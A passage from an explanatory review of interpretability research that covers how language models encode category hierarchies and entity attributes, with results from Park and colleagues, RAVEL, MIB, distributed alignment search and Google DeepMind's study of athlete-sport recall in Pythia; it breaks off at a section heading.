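Let the animal vector be (2, 0, 0), the bird vector (2, 2, 0) and the fish vector (2, 0, 2). The refinements for bird and fish, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), are both perpendicular to the animal vector. The cosine of the angle between the bird and fish vectors is 4/8, or 0.5, so they are similar but not the same.

The table puts four words in the positions the theory requires and shows how much adding a category vector to the activation changes each score.

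| Word | Position | Add animal | Add bird | Add fish − bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | (2, 2, −2) | +4 | +8 | −8 |
| Trout | (2, −2, 2) | +4 | 0 | +8 |
| Beetle | (2, −2, −2) | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding animal raises all three animals equally, so the odds between owl and trout don't change. Adding fish − bird moves probability from owl to trout and doesn't change the probability of beetle.

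If the animal vector were tilted slightly towards birds, at (2, 1, 0), adding it would raise the logit of owl by 6 and that of trout by only 2. The odds of owl against trout would rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, even though the vector was added only to indicate "animal".

### The test on open models

Park and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They repeated the noun tests on Llama 3 8B and got similar results. They kept the WordNet categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. The word counts include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

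For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. They estimated the vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from other words.

If the theory is right, v · g(word) divided by v · v should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for the rest. For most categories, this ratio was close to 1 for held-out words in the category and close to 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the ratio was close to 0 for held-out words too, so the original result depends on what the words mean or how people use them.

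Some of that success may come from different forms of the same word. "Owl", "owls" and "Owl" are separate tokens with presumably similar vectors, and Park and colleagues don't mention keeping them together when they split the words. A direction fitted to "owl" would do well on "owls" even if it didn't capture what owls share with robins. Shuffling can't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between "owl" and "owls".

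The vectors of related categories were similar, as the theory predicts, and the pattern of similarities followed WordNet. With shuffled vectors, parents and children stayed similar because they share words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a vector for a broad distinction to the activation. The table gives the average change in log-odds over all pairs of words, with the standard deviation in brackets.

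| Vector added | Effect on that distinction | Effect on a distinction one level down |
|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 (1.17) | Mammal or reptile: −0.06 (1.22) |
| From fluid to solid | 9.83 (1.11) | Crystal or food: 0.38 (1.54) |
| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | Athlete or player: −0.15 (1.14) |

The first vector multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, and on average leaves the odds of a mammal word over a reptile word unchanged. Individual pairs are less stable, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in the log-odds, which is enough to multiply or divide the odds by 3.4. Although Park and colleagues call this an intervention, they could calculate the changes from the token vectors without running the model. They had also estimated the category vectors from all the words, including the ones in these pairs. So the table confirms that the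 vectors have the intended geometry, but it can't show how the model arrives at an activation for "animal".

### How much does a right angle prove?

The best-known prediction is that the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent's vector. Across the WordNet nouns, the cosine between the two was close to 0, as predicted. But random vectors in high dimensions are also usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors of n numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma 2B.

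*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of an earlier version of the work, applied the same code to categories that shouldn't fit the pattern. The directions for joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular, although one might expect them to be opposite. Categories of random, unrelated objects also produced right angles and formed the corners of a shape, as did animal categories when the researchers replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones. The critique argues that the results are trivially true in high dimensions.

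It also offers a small proof. Suppose that a vocabulary has only six tokens, with vectors at right angles to each other, and someone declares three of them "bleggs" and three "rubes". Any consistent scheme of subcategories will satisfy Park and colleagues' relations, whatever the words mean. (The critique represents a category by the sum of its members' vectors, but the relation between parent and child needs their average.)

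The version that Park and colleagues published in 2025 has controls that answer part of this. When they replaced a category's parent with a random category, the cosine moved far from 0. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that high dimensions explain this as well. If "mammal" is perpendicular to a random category R, then

(mammal − R) · R = −R · R

which can't be 0. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71. A random parent fails this test because it is unrelated to the child, so the control says little about hierarchy.

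Shared words are another source of right angles. Suppose a child category contains only the word a, its parent contains a and b, and the two word vectors have equal length. If we represent each category by the average of its word vectors, child − parent is (a − b)/2 and the parent is (a + b)/2. Their dot product is (a · a − b · b)/4, which is 0 whatever a and b mean. Park and colleagues derive the general case, and their shuffled vectors gave right angles.

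To remove this effect, they drew a separate 70% of the words for each category. The cosine then moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with Gemma's real vectors. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning. This is their best control, but it adds less evidence than it seems to. Some bird words are now missing from the sample for "animal". In the shuffled data, those words have no connection with the animal vector, so the bird vector falls short in that direction. In the real data, the missing words reach about as far along the animal vector as the other words do, which the held-out test had already shown.

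A made-up parent category, such as "birds or furniture", could pass the same control. Suppose the centre of all bird words, a, and the centre of all furniture words, b, are equally long and perpendicular. If the category contains equal numbers of bird and furniture words, the algebra is the same as before, so "bird" minus this parent is exactly perpendicular to the parent. The controls should include such a category.

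The similarity between sibling categories is better evidence. The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" are similar in Gemma and nearly perpendicular after shuffling. High dimensions can't explain that similarity, because they push unrelated vectors towards right angles. Gemma's token vectors therefore do group related categories. This grouping needn't involve a special mechanism for hierarchy, since Nava and Wyart get nearly the same right angles from word co-occurrence alone.

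### Changing a category in the middle layers

Token vectors exist only for single tokens and are used only at the end of the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for categories in the middle layers and used names of any length. They built hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice question.

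For each level of a hierarchy, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that activations of Japanese places should share. The researchers can compute a country's direction this way without training on its cities, which allows a demanding held-out test. They fitted the maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

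A child's predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation. To intervene on a prompt such as "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. They counted the intervention as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table gives the share of correct predictions ("read") and successful interventions ("changed").

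| Model | Places: read | Places: changed | People: read | People: changed | Organisms: read | Organisms: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In the Llama models, swapping the direction for an organism's category usually changes the answer. In Qwen3 14B, the right category can be read 80% of the time, but swapping its direction changes the answer only 12% of the time. All four models show a similar gap for research topics, where the right category can be read at least 53% of the time and swapping its direction changes the answer at most 19% of the time.

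An intervention can fail even when the model uses the category, because the model may keep the same information in other directions or the intervention may be too weak. A successful intervention may also change more than the category, since the test compares only the old and new answers. In one success, Llama 3.1 8B's answer for Hank Aaron changed from baseball player to soccer player, but the researchers didn't check whether its other answers about him changed too.

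The directions for different levels can also contradict each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives) but put it among the fish instead of the mammals. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues fit each level separately, so the method doesn't force the answers to agree. The model had chosen the right answers in the multiple-choice test, so these mistakes probably lie in the directions rather than in its ability to answer.

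### Arranging categories and reasoning with them

In 2020, the linguist Allyson Ettinger tested whether BERT, Google's 2018 language model, could complete sentences such as "A robin is a ____". Klubička and Kelleher report that BERT reliably retrieved the hypernyms of nouns, the broader categories they belong to. But when Ettinger changed the sentence to "A robin is not a ____", BERT still ranked "bird" above words that would have made the sentence true. Ravichander and colleagues found in the same year that BERT often changed its answer when the wording changed slightly. They suggested that it might have memorised pairs of words rather than learned how a noun relates to its category.

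The three-dimensional example shows how this can happen in a model whose categories are perfectly arranged. Suppose "A robin is a" leads to the activation (2, 2, 0). Bird words then score 8, and trout, beetle and chair score 0. After "A robin is not a", the earlier layers have to produce an activation that makes bird words unlikely. If they produce (2, 2, 0) again, the model will again answer "bird". The word vectors are the same for both prompts, and the mistake is in the earlier layers.

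Inheritance, in which members of a category share its properties, also depends on those steps. Asking a model whether owls have feathers is a poor test of inheritance, because the model may have stored that fact about owls directly. In COMPS, a test set from 2023, Misra and colleagues used invented animals. A model should assign a higher probability to "A wug has feathers" after "A wug is a bird" than after "A wug is a fish". To do this, it has to take the wug's category from the prompt, recall the properties of birds, and apply them to the wug. A tree in the token vectors may help with the recall, but it doesn't include the wug, whose category is given only in the prompt.

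In simple prompts, many of the 22 models that Misra and colleagues tested seemed to apply a category's properties to an invented animal said to belong to it. When the prompt also introduced a second invented animal from another category, many did much worse, and some fell below chance. A model that had only associated "bird" with "feathers" could pass the simple version, but with two animals it has to keep track of which one is the bird.

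These models date from 2022 or earlier, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison with Park and colleagues is also indirect, because they measured the geometry of Gemma and Llama but did not test inheritance, while Ettinger, like Misra and colleagues, tested only models' answers.

An experiment could connect the two by combining invented animals with Sakata and colleagues' intervention. The researcher would give the model the sentence "A wug is a bird", replace the bird direction with the fish direction at "wug", and ask whether a wug has feathers or gills. If the model answered "gills", it would be using the category to infer the property, because it can't have stored either fact about wugs. Repeating the test with a second animal in the prompt would show whether the change affected only the wug.

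## Can the attributes of one entity be told apart?

A city belongs to nested categories too. Paris is in France, which is in Europe. Parisians speak French, and the city lies about 49 degrees north. These attributes are correlated across cities, so knowing one is often enough to guess the others. A probe trained to predict a city's continent may therefore be using information about its country instead.

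### Why a probe can't separate them

As with coordinates, country labels alone can be enough for a probe to predict a city's continent. If a model has one direction u for each country, a linear probe for "Europe" can add up the directions for European countries:

w = u(France) + u(Spain) + u(Poland) + …

If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, w · h is 1 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo, so the probe can get a perfect score even if the model doesn't represent continents.

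For some attributes, a researcher can pick cities where the correlation doesn't hold. Montreal and Toronto are in the same country but have different main languages, while Lisbon and São Paulo share a language but not a country. This hardly works for country and continent, because nearly all countries lie on a single continent. Russia and Turkey are among the few that span two.

An intervention can separate attributes that a probe can't. If the direction a probe found for "Europe" actually encodes the country, changing it would probably change the model's answer about the language of Paris as well as its continent.

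### One trial with Paris and Tokyo

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to run this test on a large scale. It covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 100 |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 60 |
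| Physical object | 563 | Category, colour, size, texture | 60 |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Some templates are ordinary sentences and others imitate database entries, often with a worked example first. RAVEL also includes sentences from Wikipedia that mention an entity but don't prompt for any of its attributes.

A trial for the country of Paris goes like this:

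1. Run Llama 2 7B on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". For cities, the researchers used layer 16 of 32.
2. Run the model on "Toronto is in Canada. Paris is in". At the last token of "Paris", replace only the part thought to encode the country:

h′ = h(Paris) + P(h(Tokyo) − h(Paris))

3. Check whether the answer changes from France to Japan.
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still French.

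P is a projection onto the chosen subspace (a set of directions), so everything perpendicular to that subspace stays as it was for Paris.

The Cause score is the share of trials like step 3 in which the answer changes to the other city's value. The Iso score is the share of trials like step 4 in which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score, Disentangle, is the mean of the two:

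Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An intervention that does nothing has a Cause score near 0. But its Iso score is about 95%, because the researchers selected prompts that the model usually answers correctly, so its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is about 48%. Swapping the whole activation gives a high Cause score but a low Iso score, so its Disentangle score can't be much above 50% either. A method therefore has to score clearly above 50% before its result means much.

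The Iso score also rewards some odd combinations of answers. After a perfect intervention on the country, the model would place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. If a model derives the continent from the country, no intervention on the country could produce that result. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable and treat any inseparability as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

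### How the methods compared

The methods differ in how they choose which part of the activation to swap. The table gives their Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types, on entities or prompts that were not in the training data.

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | The components that a linear classifier for the attribute relies on | 39.5 | 39.1 |
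| Sparse autoencoder | The dictionary directions that such a classifier relies on | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | The subspace whose removal most hurts a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking | Single coordinates of the activation, selected by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | The same, with training to leave other answers alone | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A subspace trained so that swapping it changes the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
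| Multi-task DAS | The same, with training to leave other answers alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods trained on the model's answers after a swap did best. On new entities, the sparse autoencoder and the probe scored nearly the same as doing nothing. For a city's language, for example, the autoencoder left other answers unchanged 91.8% of the time but changed the language only 5.0% of the time, so nearly all of its score came from having little effect.

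The two versions of DAS behave very differently on cities, as their scores on held-out cities show:

| Attribute changed | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
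| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

Ordinary DAS finds a subspace that changes the country in 84% of trials, but the other answers stay the same only 30% of the time. The subspace is therefore closer to representing the whole city than just its country, which the Cause score alone doesn't show. The multi-task version changes the country somewhat less often but leaves the other answers unchanged much more often.

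### The attributes that were hardest to separate

Country was hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. All five methods that used attribute labels or trained on swaps had trouble with these pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from any one method.

The first pair is unsurprising, since most countries have one main language. But latitude and longitude are only weakly related across cities, so we wouldn't have expected the problem from their true values. Both are numbers, though, so the shared directions for "small" and "large" that Heinzerling and Inui suspected could explain the result.

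The form of the answer also matters for time zones. When Huang and colleagues used ordinary DAS to swap the continent, the time zone changed too in 62% of trials. Many of the time zones have names like "Asia/Shanghai", so changing the continent may change the first word of the answer.

Multi-task DAS was far better at keeping a city's continent fixed while changing its other attributes, including its country. So in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the answer about a city's continent doesn't seem to depend entirely on its country, even though the continent can be derived from the country.

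The attributes also become separable gradually across layers. Country subspaces found in early layers didn't generalize to new cities. Between layers 8 and 16, the Iso score for country rose from about 0.5 to 0.8.

Verbs were the hardest entity type. On new entities, multi-task DAS scored 73.4 for cities, about 61 for both physical objects and Nobel laureates, 56.0 for occupations and 49.5 for verbs. Ordinary DAS changed a verb's past tense 92.0% of the time, but its Iso score was only 11.9. Multi-task DAS had an Iso score of 88.4 but changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. Neither method could change "kicked" without also changing "kicks", presumably because both forms depend on which verb it is.

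Among laureates, multi-task DAS changed the gender in 78.0% of trials but the award year in only 4.0%. It changed the award year more often, in 27.4% of trials, when new prompts were about laureates from the training data. There are 118 award years for 928 laureates, so the method has few examples of each. But attributes with few values can also be hard to change. An object's size has only four possible values, and the method changed it in 19.5% of trials.

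### The same cities in newer models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods on a fixed set of tasks. From RAVEL, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, kept only cities and three of their attributes: country, continent and language. Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute being changed, so the answer should change, and half ask about another attribute, so it should stay the same. The score is the percentage of correct outcomes. These are the results at each method's best layer:

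| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Gemma 2 2B: country | Gemma 2 2B: language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Llama 3.1 8B: country | Llama 3.1 8B: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Masking | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Masking on a sparse autoencoder | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Swapping the whole activation fails because it also brings over the new city's other attributes. Averaged over layers, it scored between 45 and 53, close to the 50 that a method would get by changing every answer or none. The directions of a sparse autoencoder were no better on the whole than the activation's own coordinates, which is disappointing because researchers train autoencoders to separate such mixtures.

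Other methods have since scored higher than DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report an entry that adds a simple nonlinear function to DAS during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 89 for continent and 79 for both country and language. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may learn the attribute itself, even if the model has no such variable. Powerful probes have the same problem, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better description of the model.

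*From Directions to Regions* (2026) used a method that needs less supervision. It divides the space of activations into regions without labels, then uses the benchmark's labels to choose which parts to swap. The centres of the regions alone scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. So the region in which a city's activation lies carries a lot of information about its continent but much less about its country.

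A single average can still hide the fact that a method does nothing. *PLOT* (2026) criticises earlier work for mixing pairs that should change the answer with pairs that should not, and scores the two kinds separately. Researchers can also change the balance of pairs in training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs about language five times as often as pairs about other attributes.

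SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also uses RAVEL but names the scores differently. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), its "disentangle" score measures only whether the other attribute is left alone, and its "isolation" score is the combined score. A "disentangle" score from SAEBench therefore can't be compared with those of Huang and colleagues.

### When a part does more than the whole

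The best methods on these tests learn which subspace to swap, and the training can exaggerate the swap's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show this in *Whose Effect Is It?*, using Llama 3.2 3B and RAVEL's prompts about the language of a city. They measured how far a swap moved the log-odds from the old answer to the new one. At the last layer's output for the last token, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. But swapping along a single direction trained with the usual DAS objective moved the log-odds further than the full swap on all 100 test pairs.

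How can part of an activation do more than all of it? Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

Suppose swapping the whole activation moves the log-odds by 10 and swapping only the learned part moves them by 15. Swapping the rest must then move them back by about 5. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally cancel. When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt, most of the excess disappeared.

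RAVEL and MIB count correct answers, so they can't show this excess where swapping the whole activation already changes the answer. Elsewhere, the excess can raise the score. Across their tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 16,489 places in the models where DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap. At 8,800 of these, DAS also changed significantly more answers. A high Cause score is therefore more convincing if swapping the whole activation at the same place also changes the answer. The combined scores can't be used for this comparison, because the whole swap is bound to fail on prompts where the answer should stay the same.

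### How the city and the question add up

Interventions at the name "Paris" leave the question unchanged, so they don't show what the question contributes to the answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied what the name and the question each contribute in Pythia 2.8B, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

They relied on the fact that the final activation is a sum of the outputs of all the model's components. Apart from a rescaling step, each word's score therefore also splits into a sum, with one term per component. Each attention step consists of several heads that bring in information from earlier tokens separately, and the researchers could split a head's contribution further according to which tokens the information came from. They found four sources of the answer:

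- Subject heads read mainly from "The Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read mainly from "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward steps also raise the scores of many countries.

An invented example shows how this can produce the right answer:

| Word | From "The Colosseum" | From "is in the country of" | Total |
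|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first contribution doesn't distinguish Italy from Rome, and the second doesn't distinguish Italy from Spain, so neither is enough to determine the answer alone. Italy ranks highest because it receives both contributions.

The subject heads raise the score of their attribute even when it is irrelevant. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". The output of the relation heads depended little on the subject. In prompts about capitals, they raised the scores of some cities more than others, but by nearly the same amounts for every country. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the main relation heads, the model did no worse on average.

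The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten. The researchers saw similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, though early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

If recall works this way, a question about one attribute also activates other information. Asking for the Colosseum's country, for example, also activates its city and the names of unrelated countries. A probe that reads an attribute at the last token may therefore be detecting a by-product of recall. This could be one reason Lei and Cooper were able to read an element's group after a prompt about its atomic number.

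One subject head in Pythia 2.8B extracted several related facts about countries together, including their currencies and cities. This may help explain why some attributes of cities are so hard to separate. If Llama 2 7B has a head that reads both "France" and "French" from the same part of the activation for "Paris", swapping that part will change both answers. A method could separate the two attributes only by finding another place where the model represents them separately.

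## What do arbitrary facts, real or invented, show?

A model that places magnesium in group 2 may have stored that fact or worked it out from the atomic number. A correct answer about an arbitrary fact has to come from storage or a guess. Researchers who want to study storage separately from inference therefore look for facts with as little pattern as possible.

Researchers can study real facts that a model has already learned, or invent facts and train a model on them. Real facts show how a model trained on ordinary text behaves, but nobody knows exactly how often that text stated them or in what words. Researchers can control both with invented facts, but they usually have to use a small model and artificial text.

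### From a name to a sport

In December 2023, the Google DeepMind interpretability team published an attempt to trace one type of fact through Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could name the sport of a large number of athletes. The prompt began with an example about golf, to avoid favouring any of the three possible answers, and then asked about one of 1,500 baseball, basketball or American football players. The team had kept only athletes whose sport the model got right, so its accuracy on them was 100% by construction.

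"Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can recall anything about Michael Jordan. The team arrived at a simplified circuit with three steps (it numbers the layers from 0):

1. **Joining.** Layers 0 and 1 bring information about the earlier tokens of the name to its last token.
2. **Lookup.** The feed-forward steps in layers 2 to 6 turn the joined name into an activation from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
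3. **Extraction.** Attention heads in later layers copy the sport from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of the right word.

Working backwards from the answer, the researchers took each component's output at the last token of the prompt and replaced it with the output for an athlete in another sport, letting the change affect only the final scores. Few components mattered, and the most important attention heads looked mainly at the last token of the athlete's name. One head in layer 16 accounted for much of the effect, partly because its output fed into the others. The team combined this head's weights with the output vectors for the three sports to build a linear classifier. When they used it in place of everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only to 98%. The classifier was built from the model's weights,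 without training on athletes, so it can't have learned the answers by itself as a probe might.

The same classifier read the sport with about 90% accuracy at layer 6. It lost little when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model seems to look up the sport whenever it reads the name, much as Llama 2 seems to compute a location for any place it reads about. The team could also replace the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages at little cost. The simplifications together gave these results:

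| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% |
| Extraction replaced by the linear classifier | 98% |
| Also without attention from layer 2 onwards, with enough lookup layers | 94% |
| The same, with lookup stopped at layer 6 | 85% |

Guessing among three equally common sports would give 33%, so five feed-forward layers do most of the lookup. For two-token names, the joining step is close to adding a vector for the first name to one for the surname. It was still unclear how about 50,000 neurons turn that sum into a sport.

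### The explanations that failed

Addition alone can't tell which first name goes with which surname. Suppose that the model gave each token a basketball score and added the scores up. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real basketball players score above some threshold, at least one of the mixed names must too. The lookup therefore has to respond to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", a logical AND.

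In their next post, the Google DeepMind researchers tested two accounts of how the neurons might do this. In the simpler one, individual neurons each detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and output everything the model has stored about that person. In the other, called "hash and lookup", the early layers turn each name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later layers match the codes to sports.

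| Account | What it predicts | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | The five layers don't build on each other's outputs | Cutting the paths between layers hurt performance, especially those from layer 2 |
| Single neurons | The same neurons matter for every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one said little about its effect on another |
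| Single neurons | Neurons that feed the extraction step compute the AND themselves | Typically about 23% of their AND-like response arose in the neuron itself |
| Hash and lookup | A probe can't read the sport until the lookup stage | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5 |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs, even in layer 1 |
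| Hash and lookup | Early layers break up the sum of the two vectors | The layers' outputs were mostly 60 to 70% of the way to breaking it completely |

The figure of 23% comes from comparing four kinds of name:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

Here a is a neuron's average activation. The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds the two tokens, and positive for one that responds specially to the pair. Most of the excess was already in the neurons' inputs, so earlier layers must have combined the names. The researchers thought the measure was sound but warned against relying on an experiment with so many steps.

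They rejected the single-neuron account and the strict form of hash and lookup. A looser form, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also carry some information about the sport, fits all the results, but it would also have fit many different ones. One test of it was misleading. The team removed from each athlete's activation everything that the other athletes' activations could account for, and a neuron sensitive to baseball still did somewhat better than chance on what was left. The neuron may have used information specific to each athlete, but if the activations are noisy, a direction shared by all baseball players can also survive the removal, so the test couldn't separate the two explanations.

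The layer 5 neuron was the clearest single piece of structure the team found. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which is roughly a drop in the typical probability of the right answer from 85% to 75%. But on ordinary text, the neuron also responded to some cricket reports and to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

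The post concluded that the team had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal", but the failure concerns only the lookup step. Ablations supported the account of where the model joins the names and where the sport becomes readable, and this account agrees with earlier work on other facts.

### Is there anything to find inside a lookup?

After this result, the Google DeepMind team argued that the lookup may contain no meaningful intermediate steps. The team started from its definition of pure memorisation, in which known examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is.

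1. If athletes in the same sport shared some relevant feature, the model could use it to predict the sport of a new athlete. Pure memorisation rules this out, so no such feature is available before the model has looked up the answer.
2. The activations on the way to the answer can therefore contain only shared features that are irrelevant, such as a common first name, or arbitrary mixtures of features that each identify one athlete.
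3. To explain a computation as a series of meaningful steps, researchers need features that are both shared and relevant.
4. So no such explanation exists, and the best available description is the full list of names and sports.

Any neuron can be described exactly by listing its output for each of the 1,500 athletes, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. But the resulting table only restates the neuron's behaviour.

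The first step follows from the definition. The third is much less secure, because a definition of the task doesn't settle how a network can solve it. If the strict form of hash and lookup had been right, the early layers would have produced a code for each name and the later layers would have matched codes to sports. We would understand both stages, even though neither needs a feature that basketball players share. A network with one neuron for each athlete would be wasteful but just as easy to follow. The definition supports a weaker claim, that the task gives us no particular reason to expect training to produce steps a person can read. The team does allow that the computation could be organised in a structured way. For instance, each neuron might be a poor classifier of sports, and the network might add up thousands of them. The team saw no efficient way to search through hypotheses of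 that type.

The argument also excludes features that depend on the answer, such as "plays basketball and is over 6 feet 8". This exclusion matters because the answer emerges over several layers in Pythia, and a partly formed "plays baseball" is a meaningful intermediate state, even if it doesn't explain where the information came from.

Another difficulty is that the definition covers one relation at a time, while a language model learns many. An athlete's sport is close to arbitrary given only the name, but the team fully determines it. A model could recall that Michael Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls and infer that his sport was basketball. It would still have to memorise the team, but the step from team to sport would be predictable. The experiments on Pythia neither found nor ruled out this kind of inference.

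Partial patterns in the names also weaken the conclusion. Besides the hints in surnames, the team accepts that a name's cultural origin may be a clue to the sport. If names common in the Dominican Republic are also more common among baseball players, then "Dominican name" is the kind of shared, relevant feature that pure memorisation excludes, and a model might represent it on the way to its answer. The argument would then cover only the athletes whose sport such clues don't correctly predict. If the clues gave the right sport for half of the athletes, the model would still have to memorise the other half. Pythia seems to do far better than such clues allow, so the argument probably applies to most athletes.

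The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, so that the integers gave no clues to the labels. They found these networks no easier to interpret, as the argument would lead us to expect, but failing to find an interpretation doesn't prove that none exists.

### Biographies of people who never existed

Invented facts solve the problem of clues in names. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. They drew each value independently at random, except for the city of work, which is where the employer has its headquarters. Nothing in the name Anya Briar Forger, for example, suggests that she was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

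A program generated a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a model, usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, from scratch on only these texts. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. They knew that the model had not seen the test questions before, which is rarely certain for a model trained on the internet.

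In the basic version, each person had one biography and the attributes always came in the same order. The model learned to reproduce the texts almost perfectly, predicting the start of each value with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Varying the training text changed this completely:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
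| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

More training on the basic texts didn't help. A model with 682 million parameters still answered almost no questions after 1,350 passes through the texts. It answered the questions well for the people it was fine-tuned on, so the questions weren't the problem. The model had memorised the sentences but couldn't use the facts in them in another form.

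### What the probes found at the name

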